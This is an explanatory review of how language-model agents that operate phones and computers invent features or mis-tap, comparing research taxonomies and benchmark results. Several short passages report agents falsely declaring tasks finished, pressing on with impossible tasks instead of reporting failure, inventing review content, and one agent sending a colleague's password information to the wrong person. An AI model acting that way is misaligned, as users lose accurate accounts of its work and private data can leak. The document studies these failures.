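# Planning Hallucinations and Grounding Errors in Language-Model Agents That Operate Phones and Computers

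## How an agent turns an instruction into clicks

A GUI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out requests written in ordinary language. It reads the same phone or desktop screens a person would use and issues taps, clicks, keystrokes and scrolls. Such automation is older than language models. *LLM-Powered GUI Agents in Phone Automation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) traces it from scripts that tested apps, through shortcut tools such as Tasker, to robotic process automation, in which software records a person's actions and replays them. These tools follow a fixed path and can break when a developer moves a button. A language model can choose an action to suit whatever screen appears. It also needs no special support from the app, which matters because other software can control many apps only through the screen.

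Researchers often distinguish two ways these agents go wrong. A strategic hallucination occurs when an agent bases its plan on an app, feature or screen that does not exist and for which it had no evidence. Grounding means finding a described target, such as "the search icon", on the current screen, and an agent makes a grounding error when it intends to press the right button but taps the wrong spot. Both failures can produce a useless tap, so telling them apart requires some knowledge of what happened between the instruction and the tap.

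### The loop

Each run begins with an instruction and a view of the device, usually a screenshot. Some agents also read the accessibility tree, a machine-readable list of the elements on the screen with their labels, types and positions, built mainly for screen readers and similar aids. A screenshot contains everything a person would see, but the model has to work out from pixels which shapes are buttons and where they are. The tree gives exact positions, but only for elements that the app exposes properly. Liu and colleagues point out that the tools that parse Android screens often fail on non-standard controls.

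Next the model reasons, usually in writing, about what is on the screen, what it has done so far and what to do next. It then chooses an action, which has a type and arguments. A tap needs coordinates, typing needs a string of text, and a scroll needs a direction. Ordinary software performs the action on the device and captures the new screen, and the model repeats the process. The run ends when the model marks the task as finished or reaches the step limit. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with its screenshots, written reasoning and actions in order.

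Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, in *Co-EPG*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, write the loop down as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting step by step while seeing only part of the situation. At step $t$ the agent has the task description $Q$, the current observation $o_t$, and the history of its own earlier actions, $h_t = \{a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}\}$. From these it produces an action with three components:

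$$a_t = (a_t^{\text{coord}},\ a_t^{\text{type}},\ a_t^{\text{value}})$$

The agent must choose where to act, what kind of action to take, and any content to supply, such as the text to type.

The environment is partially observable because the agent sees only what is on the current screen. A list of results may continue below the edge, and a setting that will block the next step may be three menus away. In this formulation, the history contains past actions but no past screens, so the agent loses whatever it read a few screens ago unless it wrote it down. Many agents therefore also keep written notes or a few recent screenshots.

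### A task in two apps

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a well-reviewed ramen restaurant in the maps app and write a summary of it in the notes app. A correct run on a typical phone goes like this.

1. Open the maps app.
2. Tap the search field.
3. Type "ramen" and submit the search.
4. Compare ratings and review counts in the results, scrolling if necessary, and tap a restaurant that does well on both.
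5. Tap the reviews tab on the restaurant's page.
6. Read enough reviews to summarise them, and keep the name, the rating and the main points.
7. Leave the maps app and open the notes app.
8. Tap the button that creates a new note.
9. Type the summary.
10. Check that the note contains the text, save it if the app does not do so by itself, and declare the task finished.

The steps can vary somewhat. An agent could create the empty note first, or press a "Restaurants" shortcut and filter from there. But step 9 is useless without step 6, and by step 9 the reviews are no longer on the screen. The agent must also decide what "well-reviewed" means, since a restaurant with 4.9 stars from six people may be a worse answer than one with 4.5 stars from two thousand.

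Steps 2, 4, 5 and 8 each need a tap on a particular element. For each tap, the agent must decide which element to press and find where it is. Agents differ in whether one model does both.

### One model or several

In a modular agent, a planner decides what to do next and an executor turns that decision into a concrete action. Zhao and colleagues use this design. Their planner, $\pi$, reads the task, the observation and the history, and writes a short plan $p_t$ along with the action's type and value:

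$$(p_t,\ a_t^{\text{type}},\ a_t^{\text{value}}) = \pi(Q, o_t, h_t)$$

A second model, $\phi$, does the grounding. It receives the screenshot and the plan, and returns coordinates:

$$a_t^{\text{coord}} = \phi(o_t^{\text{vision}}, p_t)$$

At step 5 of the ramen task, the planner might write "the reviews tab below the restaurant's name" with the action type "tap", and the grounding model would return a point on the screen. The grounding model never receives the task or the history, so it cannot check whether the plan suits the task. The formula also gives it no way to report that the target is missing, so it still returns a point if the planner describes a "Send to Notes" button that the maps app does not have.

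Modular agents can have more than two parts. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that splits phone tasks among five model-driven parts. Merging the five into one lowered the success rate by 26.1 percentage points.

The alternative is a single model that takes in $Q$, $o_t$ and $h_t$ and outputs the whole action, including coordinates. Developers train such models on large collections of trajectories, or train them first to locate elements and then to plan. This design avoids the errors that occur when one component words a plan badly and another misreads it, but it makes faults harder to trace.

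Suppose the tap at step 5 lands on "Directions", right beside the reviews tab. If separate models do the planning and grounding, the trajectory contains the planner's sentence next to the coordinates. The grounding model made the error if that sentence names the reviews tab, and the planner made it if the sentence names "Directions". An engineer can also replace one model and keep the other. Zhao and colleagues list results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the planner with different grounding models on AndroidControl, a set of recorded phone steps. When the planner had only the overall goal, changing the grounding model from SeeClick to UGround-V1-2B raised the share of correct steps from 41.8% to 50.0%.

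When a single model both chooses the target and produces the coordinates, planning errors are hard to distinguish from grounding errors. If the model writes no reasoning before it acts, the only evidence is the point it selected. A point on "Directions" could mean that the model chose that button, or that it chose the reviews and missed by a few millimetres. Written reasoning helps a good deal when it is available, but the coordinates don't have to follow from it. Researchers also can't test a substitute for the part that locates the target, because the same network does both jobs.

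Even when planning and grounding are handled by separate models, a vaguely worded plan can make it unclear which model made the error. Zhao and colleagues had no direct way to grade plans while training their planner, so they gave each plan to several grounding models and checked where each model placed its coordinates. The plan scored 1 for each model that placed them inside the target's bounding box and 0 for each that did not, and the planner's reward was a weighted sum of these scores. Under that rule, "tap the icon at the top" will often score 0 on a screen with three icons at the top, even if the planner chose the right one, because the grounding model can pick the wrong icon, as a person given the same instruction might.

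### Benchmarks and scores in late 2026

OSWorld is the usual test for desktop agents. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes it as 361 tasks on a virtual machine running Ubuntu Linux, scored by an evaluation function. Current scores mostly come from OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from 7 August, lists Intelligence-Indeed Agent first with 90.2%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% as a single model, without using the accessibility tree or writing code to act.

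The median task in OSWorld takes a person about two minutes. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) replaces these tasks with 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim using evidence from receipts, email and a bank account, and react to a message that arrives halfway through. To fully complete a task, an agent must pass every checkpoint, of which there are about 27 on average; a partial score gives credit for the checkpoints it passes. At release, the best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks, and its failures had little to do with basic control of the interface.

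That figure has since roughly doubled, though the exact increase depends on which run is used. In early December 2026, Claude Opus 5 led Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard with 44.33% full completion and a partial score of 77.67%. A second entry for the same model at the same effort setting scored 31.43%, with no explanation of the gap. Steel, which tracks published results, warns that two releases of the benchmark differ in their tasks and grading, and that developers do not all run the same version. Anthropic's 41.7% full completion for Claude Fable 5.1 comes from modified tasks. OpenAI's 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra is a partial score and, according to Steel, covers only the offline subset of tasks. These results suggest that the best agents now complete between 30% and 45% of workflows in full.

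AndroidWorld is the phone counterpart of OSWorld. It has 116 tasks in 20 real apps, randomises details such as names and dates so that agents cannot memorise the tasks, and checks success from the state of the device. Favreau and colleagues report that five systems stood at 100% on the public leaderboard on 9 November 2026. Their own system solved every task at least once in three attempts. The human baseline is 80%, and the best single end-to-end model, MobileRL-9B, scores 80.2%. Elaborate systems therefore lead single models by much more on phones than on OSWorld-Verified.

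AndroidControl tests agents on recorded screens rather than a live phone. The agent sees one screen at a time and predicts the next action, which a scorer compares with what a human demonstrator did. A high-level instruction gives the agent only the overall goal, while a low-level one also describes the next step. Zhao and colleagues report 83.1% of steps correct, averaged over both conditions, which is 1.4 points above the previous best. Because the scorer compares each action with the recording, an agent can lose marks for a sensible choice, such as opening the notes app first when the demonstrator started with maps.

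ScreenSpot-Pro tests grounding under hard conditions, without any planning. The model gets a phrase that identifies one element and a high-resolution screenshot of professional software crowded with small icons and panels. It answers with a location, which counts as correct if it falls inside the element's bounding box.

An agent that completes a third of OSWorld fails many easy tasks. At 86%, most of those failures are gone, and the rest may be of quite different kinds. So when an older study finds that most errors are grounding errors, or that most are planning errors, the finding describes only the models and tasks it tested.

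Success rates also don't show why an agent failed. An agent that never opened the maps app and one that typed a perfect summary into the wrong field both score zero on the ramen task if the test is whether the note exists. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 desktop tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses language models to judge whether the agent met each one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on it, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. Dong looks at the process because an agent that makes keyboard mistakes needs a different fix from one that clicks imprecisely.

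## What counts as a strategic hallucination and what counts as a grounding error

An engineer who wants to fix an agent has to know whether it planned badly or tapped inaccurately. Researchers use the names for these failures differently, so two studies could report different causes for the same failed run. "Hallucination" can refer to an invented feature, a forgotten instruction or a tap that misses by a few pixels. Some researchers use "grounding error" only for taps that miss their intended target, while others also include taps that land on the button the agent intended, if that was the wrong button.

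### Where the term comes from

The phrase "strategic hallucination" appears to originate with Zhou, Li and colleagues in *Mobile-Agent-RAG*, a November 2025 paper for the 2026 AAAI conference. They built a phone agent that looks up human-written plans and examples of correct actions. To explain why an agent needs such help, they describe "strategic hallucinations" in high-level planning and "operational errors" in using the screen. They blame both on the agent's heavy reliance on the fixed knowledge inside its model.

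The paper never defines a strategic hallucination. The closest it comes is a case study in which the planner of an earlier agent, Mobile-Agent-E, sometimes produces "suboptimal plans" on unfamiliar screens. A suboptimal plan needn't contain anything invented, since it could take a long route through real menus. The two works the paper cites for the term appear, from their titles, to be about planning errors in general.

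They don't count strategic hallucinations either. Their error chart sorts failed runs by which of three rules the agent broke: it took more than 30 steps, wrongly judged the task complete, or repeated one action more than five times in a row. An agent that relies on an invented button could break any of these rules, by wandering until it runs out of steps, assuming the button worked and stopping, or tapping the same spot repeatedly. An agent that keeps missing a real button could fail in the same three ways.

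Their "operator accuracy" score doesn't separate the failures either. An action counts as correct only if the agent executes it successfully and it contributes to progress, so an accurate tap that follows a bad plan lowers the score. The paper also uses "operational error" broadly. In its case study, Mobile-Agent-E's executor often confuses buttons that look alike, which is a mistake about which element to press as much as about where it is. Zhou and colleagues therefore name two kinds of failure but give no evidence of how often agents invent things.

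### Invented features and bad plans

In the narrow sense, a plan counts as a strategic hallucination only if it relies on something invented without evidence. The idea predates the term. The 2024 survey *Understanding the planning of LLM agents* warns that plans may include actions on items missing from the environment, but it gives this only as an example of hallucination, which in its usage also includes irrational plans and failures to follow complex instructions.

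In the wide sense, any planning error is a hallucination. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026), which is about responding to cyberattacks rather than operating screens, goes further and applies the word to any action that does not help complete the task. In one of its two examples, the model tries to patch a vulnerability that does not exist, which would also be a hallucination in the narrow sense. In the other, the model shuts down a system component that has nothing to do with the incident, which is a hallucination only in the wide sense because the component is real.

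*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), another survey, falls in between. It attributes hallucinated plans to agents misreading the objects they can operate and answering confidently when a problem lies beyond their knowledge. An agent that misreads an object can make a false assumption without inventing anything. For example, it may know that the maps app has a filter button but be wrong about what the button filters.

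The narrow sense is more useful for diagnosis. Anyone with the phone can check whether a feature exists, and finding that it doesn't suggests giving the agent better information about the app, whereas knowing only that the plan was bad suggests no particular remedy. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, separate invented features from plans that violate the instructions and plans that go in circles.

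The condition about evidence is harder to apply. An agent has to plan for screens it has not opened yet, so it constantly refers to things it cannot see. Suppose it plans to open the notes app and tap the button for a new note, but this app starts a blank note by itself. The agent's guess was wrong but reasonable, because most notes apps have that button. If the user had mentioned a "Send to Notes" button in the maps app, the agent would also have had a reason to look for it.

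Now suppose the button existed when the developers trained the model, but an update has since removed it. The agent has some evidence that the button exists, though it is out of date. Whether to call this a hallucination depends on how much confidence the old knowledge deserved. An agent that opens the menu to check has made a reasonable guess, but one that builds the rest of its plan on the button without looking has gone well beyond its evidence.

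### Missed targets and wrong targets

In *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) count a failure as a grounding error only if the agent intends the correct visible target and chooses a compatible type of action, but the action misses the target. The agent's written reasoning must show that it had the right target in mind. If it had another target in mind, they classify the failure as a misunderstanding of the task or of the screen.

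In the loose sense, a grounding error is any wrong click. Dong and colleagues' grounding category is nearly as broad. It includes choosing the wrong coordinates or the wrong control, as long as the agent's intention was plausible. An agent that wants to read reviews and deliberately presses "Directions" could therefore count as making a grounding error. Under the strict definition it could not, because the agent hit the control it meant to press.

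An agent makes a target-selection error when it aims accurately at the wrong element, and much of the disagreement between studies is about how to classify this error. The loose sense of grounding error is easier to apply, since a labeller can often see where the click landed without knowing which element the agent meant to press. But it combines faults that need different fixes. Better aim will not help an agent that believes a star icon opens the reviews. The strict sense separates these faults, but to apply it a labeller needs evidence of what the agent intended, and some agents write no reasoning.

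Some researchers also call grounding errors hallucinations. *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness* (2025) tests whether models can locate icons and sorts the wrong answers into "biased", "misleading" and "confusion" hallucinations. *NaturalGAIA* (2025), a benchmark of long tasks, attributes some execution failures to "visual hallucinations" about the coordinates of elements on crowded screens. A high hallucination rate in such studies may mean only that the agent is bad at locating elements on the screen.

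### A formal definition

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HalluClear*, define hallucination for GUI agents mathematically. An action $a_t$ is hallucinated if two conditions hold:

$$\pi(a^* \mid \tilde{s}_t) < \pi(a_t \mid \tilde{s}_t)$$

$$Q^*(\tilde{s}_t, a_t) < Q^*(\tilde{s}_t, a^*) - \delta$$

In words, the agent prefers this action to the best one available, and this action is worse by more than a set tolerance. The symbols have the following meanings.

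- $\tilde{s}_t$ is the information state, which is everything the agent has to go on at step $t$: the current screen, the user's instruction, and the history of earlier screens and actions.
- $\pi$ is the agent's policy, the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. $\pi(a_t \mid \tilde{s}_t)$ is the probability of $a_t$ given that information.
- $Q^*(\tilde{s}_t, a)$ is the value of an action $a$: the reward to expect if the agent takes it now and from then on follows the best possible policy among those that use only the information state.
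- $a^*$ is the action with the highest value.
- $\delta$ is the tolerance, a number greater than zero.

Some made-up numbers show how the conditions work. The reward is 1 for completing the ramen task and 0 otherwise, so an action's value is the chance of eventual success. On the restaurant's page, tapping the reviews tab has a value of 0.90. Tapping "Directions" has a value of 0.87, because a good agent would then go back. Declaring the task finished has a value of 0. The example uses a $\delta$ of 0.05.

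An agent that prefers "Directions" makes a mistake, but it loses only 0.03, which is within the tolerance. An agent that prefers to declare the task finished loses 0.90, so its action is hallucinated. Suppose instead the agent gives the reviews tab a probability of 95% and "finished" only 2%, and random sampling selects "finished". The run fails, but the action does not meet the definition because the agent did not prefer it.

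The definition does not refer to existence, planning or grounding. A skipped step can satisfy it, and so can a tap that misses its target, but an invented button may not if looking for it takes almost no effort. The definition therefore separates serious mistakes from minor ones but barely distinguishes between kinds of mistake.

### Why hidden information does not count

Jin and colleagues judge the agent only against what it could have known. Researchers often have more information than the agent, such as the DOM (a browser's internal description of a web page) or a replay that shows how the run turned out. An oracle policy with this privileged information, written $\tilde{s}^p$, can avoid mistakes that the agent could not foresee.

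The argument for excluding this information runs as follows. Let $\phi$ be the mapping that takes a privileged state and removes everything the agent can't see. Two privileged states may look identical to the agent once $\phi$ has done this. The agent must then behave in the same way in both, whereas the oracle can treat them differently. Every policy open to the agent is also open to the oracle, so the agent's best result cannot exceed the oracle's:

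$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\tilde{s}}} \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{R}(\tau)] \le J_{\text{ora}}$$

Here $\Pi_{\tilde{s}}$ is the set of policies that use only the information state, $\mathcal{R}(\tau)$ is the reward for a trajectory $\tau$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible runs, and $J_{\text{ora}}$ is the oracle's average reward. The agent earns a lower average reward than the oracle when situations that look the same require different actions, a problem known as perceptual aliasing.

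A maps app might have two unlabelled menus, with saved places in the left menu on half of all phones and in the right menu on the other half. An agent that can't tell these phones apart will open the wrong menu first half the time on average, and no agent with the same information could do better. Judged against an oracle that knows the version, those first taps would still count as errors.

Nobody can compute the best policy for a real phone, so Jin and colleagues rely instead on human experts who see only what the agent saw. They also give no numerical value for $\delta$. Labellers use their judgement to apply the tolerance, through a category called "no fatal hallucination". This category covers small reasoning slips that don't change the decision, as well as valid actions that differ from the recorded answer, such as using the phone's back command when the demonstrator tapped a back arrow.

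### The eight subtypes in HalluClear

To see what kinds of mistakes agents make, Jin and colleagues examined failures by three models on AndroidControl and GUI-Odyssey, another collection of recorded phone tasks. They sorted the failures into eight subtypes. Four are perception hallucinations:

- Screenshot state: the agent misjudges the condition of the whole screen, for example by acting while a list is still loading.
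- Element existence: it sees an element that is not there.
- Element attribute: it gets an element's appearance, function or manner of use wrong, such as tapping a slider that it should drag. This subtype also covers overlooking an element that is present.
- Element relation: it gets the position or relationship of elements wrong, such as choosing the wrong cell in a timetable.

The other four are reasoning hallucinations:

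- Instruction: the agent ignores an explicit instruction for the current step. In one case the instruction was to click the first slide, and the agent tried to open the settings.
- Context: it contradicts the list of permitted actions, the history or its own reasoning.
- Logic: its reasoning does not hold together. One agent decided to go back in order to find meeting information, although going back would not lead there.
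- Fact: it lacks general knowledge and makes something up. Asked for the weather in Paris, one agent chose Parinacota, a hamlet in Chile.

A grounding error in the strict sense usually belongs under "element relation". If an agent means to tap a three-dot icon but hits empty space beside it, the main cause under the labelling rules is a shift in coordinates. A tap that lands on another element is harder to label. In one case, the agent wanted a map's "Layers" button but pressed an unrelated part of the map. Its reasoning named the button without describing it, so the labellers allowed three explanations: the agent had the wrong idea of the button, got its location wrong, or acted against its own reasoning. In a similar case, the agent had described the button's shape correctly, which ruled out the first explanation but not the other two.

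Strategic hallucinations in the narrow sense are harder to classify. "Element existence" is the closest match, but it applies only to the current screen, and an agent that plans to use an imaginary export feature three screens later has not yet misperceived anything. "Fact" doesn't cover this error either, because Jin and colleagues restrict it to general knowledge. They exclude facts about interfaces because otherwise almost every error could count as ignorance of one. They built the taxonomy from single steps in recorded tasks, so it has no obvious category for a plan that goes wrong before the agent reaches the relevant screen.

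### Unfaithful actions and merely wrong ones

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucinated action as one that is unfaithful to the information in front of the agent, and distinguishes three kinds. An action is unfaithful to the task instructions if it violates the goal or if the agent is acting on wishes the user never expressed. It is unfaithful to the interaction history if the agent repeats a finished step or ignores what happened earlier. It is unfaithful to the environment if the agent clicks a button that does not exist or assumes it has reached a screen when it has not.

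Zhang and colleagues count only some wrong actions as hallucinations. An agent may also choose a button at random because it does not know the software, plan illogically, or lose part of the history because its context window is too short. They class these as ordinary errors because the agent has not fabricated or misperceived anything. Under HalluClear's definition, a random choice could still be a hallucination if it had bad consequences and an expert with the same information would have known better.

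One example from Zhang and colleagues contains both kinds of error. In a simulated workplace, an agent has to send several people messages about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tries to open a conversation with Mark Johnson but words the command incorrectly, which they attribute to its limited knowledge of how the page works. The screen still shows the conversation with Mike, but the agent assumes Mark's is open and sends Mark's information to Mike. Sending that message is the hallucinated action.

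MIRAGE-Bench reproduces such moments by freezing a run just before the likely hallucination and asking a model for the next action. Another language model then judges whether the action is faithful to the context. The test cases cover six risky situations:

- questions that fall outside the task;
- actions that do not have the expected effect;
- goals that the environment cannot satisfy;
- unclear or misleading instructions;
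- histories that contain repeated or failed actions;
- distracting pop-ups.

Impossible goals are especially relevant to strategic hallucination because an agent that will not report failure may invent a way to succeed. However, the three kinds of unfaithfulness do not separate planning from grounding. A planner could invent a nonexistent button, which contradicts the environment, or a command outside the permitted set, which contradicts the instructions.

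### Two counterfactual tests

Two questions help to separate the failures, whatever name a study gives them. The first is whether the agent's plan would have worked if the agent had carried out every action perfectly. The second is whether a perfect plan would have worked given how the agent actually carried out its actions.

Two hypothetical replacements distinguish grounding errors from planning errors. The first replaces the agent's executor with an oracle that presses exactly what the planner describes. The second keeps the executor but gives it a correct description of the next step. If only the first replacement would have made the step succeed, the agent made a grounding error. If only the second would have, the agent made a planning error, which is also a strategic hallucination in the narrow sense if the plan relied on something invented.

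The following four variants of the ramen task are constructed illustrations, not recorded runs.

1. On the restaurant's page, the planner writes "tap Send to Notes". The maps app has no such button, and the executor taps "Share" instead. A perfect hand would have had nothing to press. With a correct plan, to read the reviews and then open the notes app, the same executor would have managed. This is a strategic hallucination in the narrow sense.
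2. The planner chooses a restaurant, skips its reviews and goes straight to the notes app to write a summary. Every tap lands where it should. A perfect hand would have changed nothing, while a better plan would have saved the run. This is a planning error, but the plan uses only real features, so it is a strategic hallucination only in the wide sense. If the agent makes up what the reviewers said, it has invented content for the note, which is a different fault from inventing a feature.
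3. The planner writes "tap the reviews tab below the restaurant's name", and the tap lands on "Directions". A perfect hand would have saved this step. Replacing the plan would not have helped, because it was already correct. This is a grounding error in the strict sense.
4. The planner writes "tap the star icon to open the reviews", and the executor hits the star, which adds the restaurant to a list of favourites. A perfect hand would have hit the same star, while a correct plan would have named the reviews tab. This is a target-selection error.

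Researchers could classify the star error in several ways. Choi and colleagues would exclude it from grounding errors because the agent intended the wrong target. Dong and colleagues could include it, since the agent had a plausible aim and chose the wrong control. Under HalluClear it fits the "element attribute" category, because the agent misunderstood what the star does.

Whether an error counts as planning or grounding also depends on how much detail the plan contains. Suppose the planner had written only "open the reviews" and the executor had chosen the star. A perfect executor would have tapped the reviews tab, so under the test the error would be the executor's, even though the tap is the same as when the planner chooses the star. A study that uses these tests therefore has to specify where planning ends and execution begins.

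Some failures don't have a single cause. When a plan is vague, either clearer wording or a correct guess by the executor would prevent the failure. In other cases, both the planner and the executor need fixing, because the planner named a button that doesn't exist and the executor would have missed the right one anyway. The perfect plan should also use only information available to the agent, for the reason Jin and colleagues give. Otherwise, the test will count it as a planning error when the planner doesn't know about menus it could not have seen.

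### What different papers call these failures

Two more papers use familiar words in ways that can mislead. In *MemGUI-Agent* (2026), "process hallucination" means losing track of the goal or the procedure, for example by skipping a step or stopping too soon, even if the agent doesn't invent an app or a feature. "Output hallucination" means that the agent saw the right information but later remembered or reported it incorrectly. *MAS-Bench* (2025) tests phone agents that can use shortcuts as well as taps. Its "execution and formulation errors" concern shortcuts that the agents created themselves, not missed taps.

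The table groups each paper's terms by the failure they most resemble. The match is approximate, and some terms cover failures on both sides.

| Source | Faults in deciding what to do | Faults in reading the screen or acting on it | How the terms can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Strategic hallucination | Operational error | Neither term has a precise definition |
| Dong and colleagues | Specification violation, plan loop, hallucinated feature | Grounding failure | Grounding includes choosing the wrong control |
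| Choi and colleagues | Cognitive failure, hidden operation blindness | Visual state misunderstanding, grounding error | Grounding errors require the right intended target |
| Jin and colleagues | Instruction, context, logic and fact hallucinations | State, existence, attribute and relation hallucinations | Missed taps count as hallucinations |
| Zhang and colleagues | Unfaithfulness to instructions or history | Unfaithfulness to the environment | Errors from ignorance or poor logic are not hallucinations |
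| *NaturalGAIA* | Planning and reasoning error, knowledge deficit | Operational error, perceptual error | "Operational" is one of five categories, not half of a pair |
| *MemGUI-Agent* | Process hallucination, knowledge deficiency | No separate term for a missed tap | Output hallucination is mainly a fault in retaining or reporting facts |
| *MAS-Bench* | Selection and planning error, behavioral and adaptation error | Execution and formulation error | "Execution" refers to shortcuts the agent created |
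| *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness* | None | Biased, misleading and confusion hallucinations | All three are errors in locating an icon |

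## Why agents invent steps, apps and features

Researchers have proposed five main reasons why an agent's plan might include something that does not exist. The agent may remember a different app or an older version, plan before it has seen the relevant screens, or not know the procedure for unfamiliar software. A familiar phrase may lead it to choose a prominent button, or its training may have rewarded finishing a task over reporting that the task is impossible.

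Experiments have tested how an unfamiliar app, an early plan and a missing procedure affect agents, but they mostly measure whether the agent succeeded, and an agent can fail without inventing anything. The explanation about prominent buttons is so far only an assertion. Several experiments show that agents continue with impossible tasks, but they don't show that training causes this.

### Knowledge of the wrong app

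Zhou and colleagues blame strategic hallucinations on the model's knowledge, which stays fixed when an app changes. A model that has read about many notes apps with an "Export" menu may also plan to use that menu in an app that never had one. People make the same mistake. *OSWorld* (2024), the paper that introduced the desktop benchmark, includes 30 impossible tasks built on features that real users had asked about but the software had dropped or never had.

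If agents rely on what they remember about particular apps, they should do worse when the app changes but the task stays the same. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Android phones. Its benchmark, AnyAppBench, has 100 tasks in ten categories, such as contacts, maps and calendars. Each task runs in the app that AndroidWorld uses for that category and in several others that do the same job. This gives 520 combinations of task and app, with 11 original apps and 41 new ones. The instruction and success condition stay the same across apps, and a program checks the result. The researchers kept a combination only if a person could finish it with the agents' six basic actions, such as tapping and swiping.

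Eleven agents completed on average 38.7% of the tasks in the original apps and 27.3% in the new ones. Including two more agents, which pair a strong planner with a separate grounding model, raises the averages to 43.6% and 31.4%, but the gap remains. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the eleven on tasks taken from AndroidWorld, completed 81.1% of them in the original apps and 52.1% in the new ones. The gap is not explained by some developers having tuned their agents on AndroidWorld's tasks, because success across all 13 agents fell by 13.3 points on those tasks and by 13.8 points on tasks that Tran and colleagues wrote themselves.

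So the app affects success, but perhaps not because of memory. Some of the new apps may be harder to use, since the human check shows only that each task is possible. On the contacts tasks from AndroidWorld, average success was 84.6% in Google Contacts and 9.0% in Connect You. On the newly written maps tasks, agents succeeded more often in Organic Maps, a new app (43.2%), than in the original, OsmAnd (35.2%). Tran and colleagues also note that nobody outside the companies knows which apps appeared in most of these models' training data. Running the same agent on two versions of one app would test for outdated knowledge more directly.

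An agent can fail in a new app without inventing anything. In one run, GPT-5.1 had to create a contact and mark it as a favourite. It succeeded in Google Contacts. In Right Contact, it entered the name and number but never finished saving the contact and marking it as a favourite.

Human annotators labelled 559 failed runs by cause. They attributed 151 (27%) to planning, 194 (35%) to grounding and 51 (9%) to both. The other 163 involved faults in the agent's software, the app or the test, or had causes the annotators could not determine. The planning category includes skipped steps and early stops, so invented features probably account for only part of the 36% of failures in which planning played a role.

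These shares varied between groups of apps. For tasks, notes, finance, music and calendar apps, annotators blamed planning for 15% of failures and grounding for 39%. For messaging, files, maps, contacts and clock apps, they blamed planning for 45% and grounding for 29%. The difference may be real, but different people labelled different categories and each run got only one label, so it may also reflect differences between the annotators.

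Language models did no better as judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro attributed most failures to planning for almost every agent, while a Qwen model attributed them to grounding and to errors in carrying out actions. Over 4,525 failed runs, the two chose the same label 25.9% of the time. Their kappa was 0.056, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini agreed with the human label in 45.1% of cases.

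Both judges' labels showed failures in new apps shifting towards trouble operating the interface. The share of failures in carrying out actions rose from 11.3% to 18.3% under Gemini's labels, and the share of grounding failures rose from 42.2% to 46.7% under Qwen's. If false memories of apps caused most of the drop, the share of planning failures should have risen instead.

### Plans made before the screens appear

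An agent that writes its whole plan at the start has to guess what later screens contain, and may then treat the guess as fact. In an experiment that comes close to testing this, Tran and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a short list of sub-goals for each task from the instruction alone. Five agents then attempted the tasks with and without the list. In messaging, files, maps, contacts and clock apps, the list raised the success rate from 37.8% to 40.9%. In the other five categories, it lowered the rate from 18.3% to 14.8%. Of all 5,165 matched pairs of runs, 402 had a success only with the list and 431 only without it.

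A plan written blind therefore made little difference on average, though it could have a large effect in a particular app. Success rose from 48% to 70% in Google Contacts and fell from 41% to 24% in a notes app called neutriNote. The plans listed only general steps and never named a button or menu in a specific app. They could mislead an agent about the order of the work, but were unlikely to make it look for a button that didn't exist. The experiment provides little evidence about plans that do name buttons or menus.

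Other evidence suggests that seeing the right screen is often not enough to prevent these errors. In *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, 50 tasks whose flaw became visible only after several steps. For example, the agent might reach the page where it expected an item and find the item missing. The model correctly stopped and reported the problem in 2% of the tasks. With a prompt telling it to check whether the instruction made sense, it stopped in 12%. Early planning can explain why the agent expected the item, but not why it continued after reaching the page.

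Agents also sometimes act before gathering information that they could easily get. *OS-MAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 416 everyday desktop tasks. One agent began filling in a form before reading the emails that contained the details. Another started a transaction before checking the wallet's balance. Both would then have to guess the missing information. Chen and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate failures, so they do not show how common the problem is.

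### Unfamiliar procedures

Many software functions are not visible on the screen. Reaching one may take a right-click, a keyboard shortcut or a menu with an unhelpful name. An agent that does not know the procedure may invent a step that sounds plausible.

Choi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini's most common failure on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, was "hidden operation blindness". Grounding errors were most common on WebForge, a set of web tasks, and on recorded screens from AgentNetBench the model most often misread the state of the screen. If hidden operation blindness reflects missing knowledge, such gaps may matter more in desktop software than on the web. However, the failures were labeled after the runs ended, so the labels don't establish that missing knowledge caused them.

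An experiment that supplies the knowledge is better evidence. *OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) has 100 long, repetitive desktop tasks, such as entering a stack of receipts into an expense report. Each task takes roughly 50 to 200 steps. People complete 82.6% of the tasks, while the best agent, GPT-5.4 with its built-in computer use, completed 11.5%. Because so few agents finish a whole task, Wu and colleagues also score subtasks, such as entering one receipt correctly.

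Researchers recorded a person doing a few subtasks and turned the recording into a graph of steps with descriptions and screenshots. At each step, the agent could look up the part of the graph that matched what it was about to do. This raised the share of correct subtasks from 25% to 41% for Agent S2.5, an agent framework running GPT-5, and from 7% to 19% for GPT-5.4 mini, a much weaker agent.

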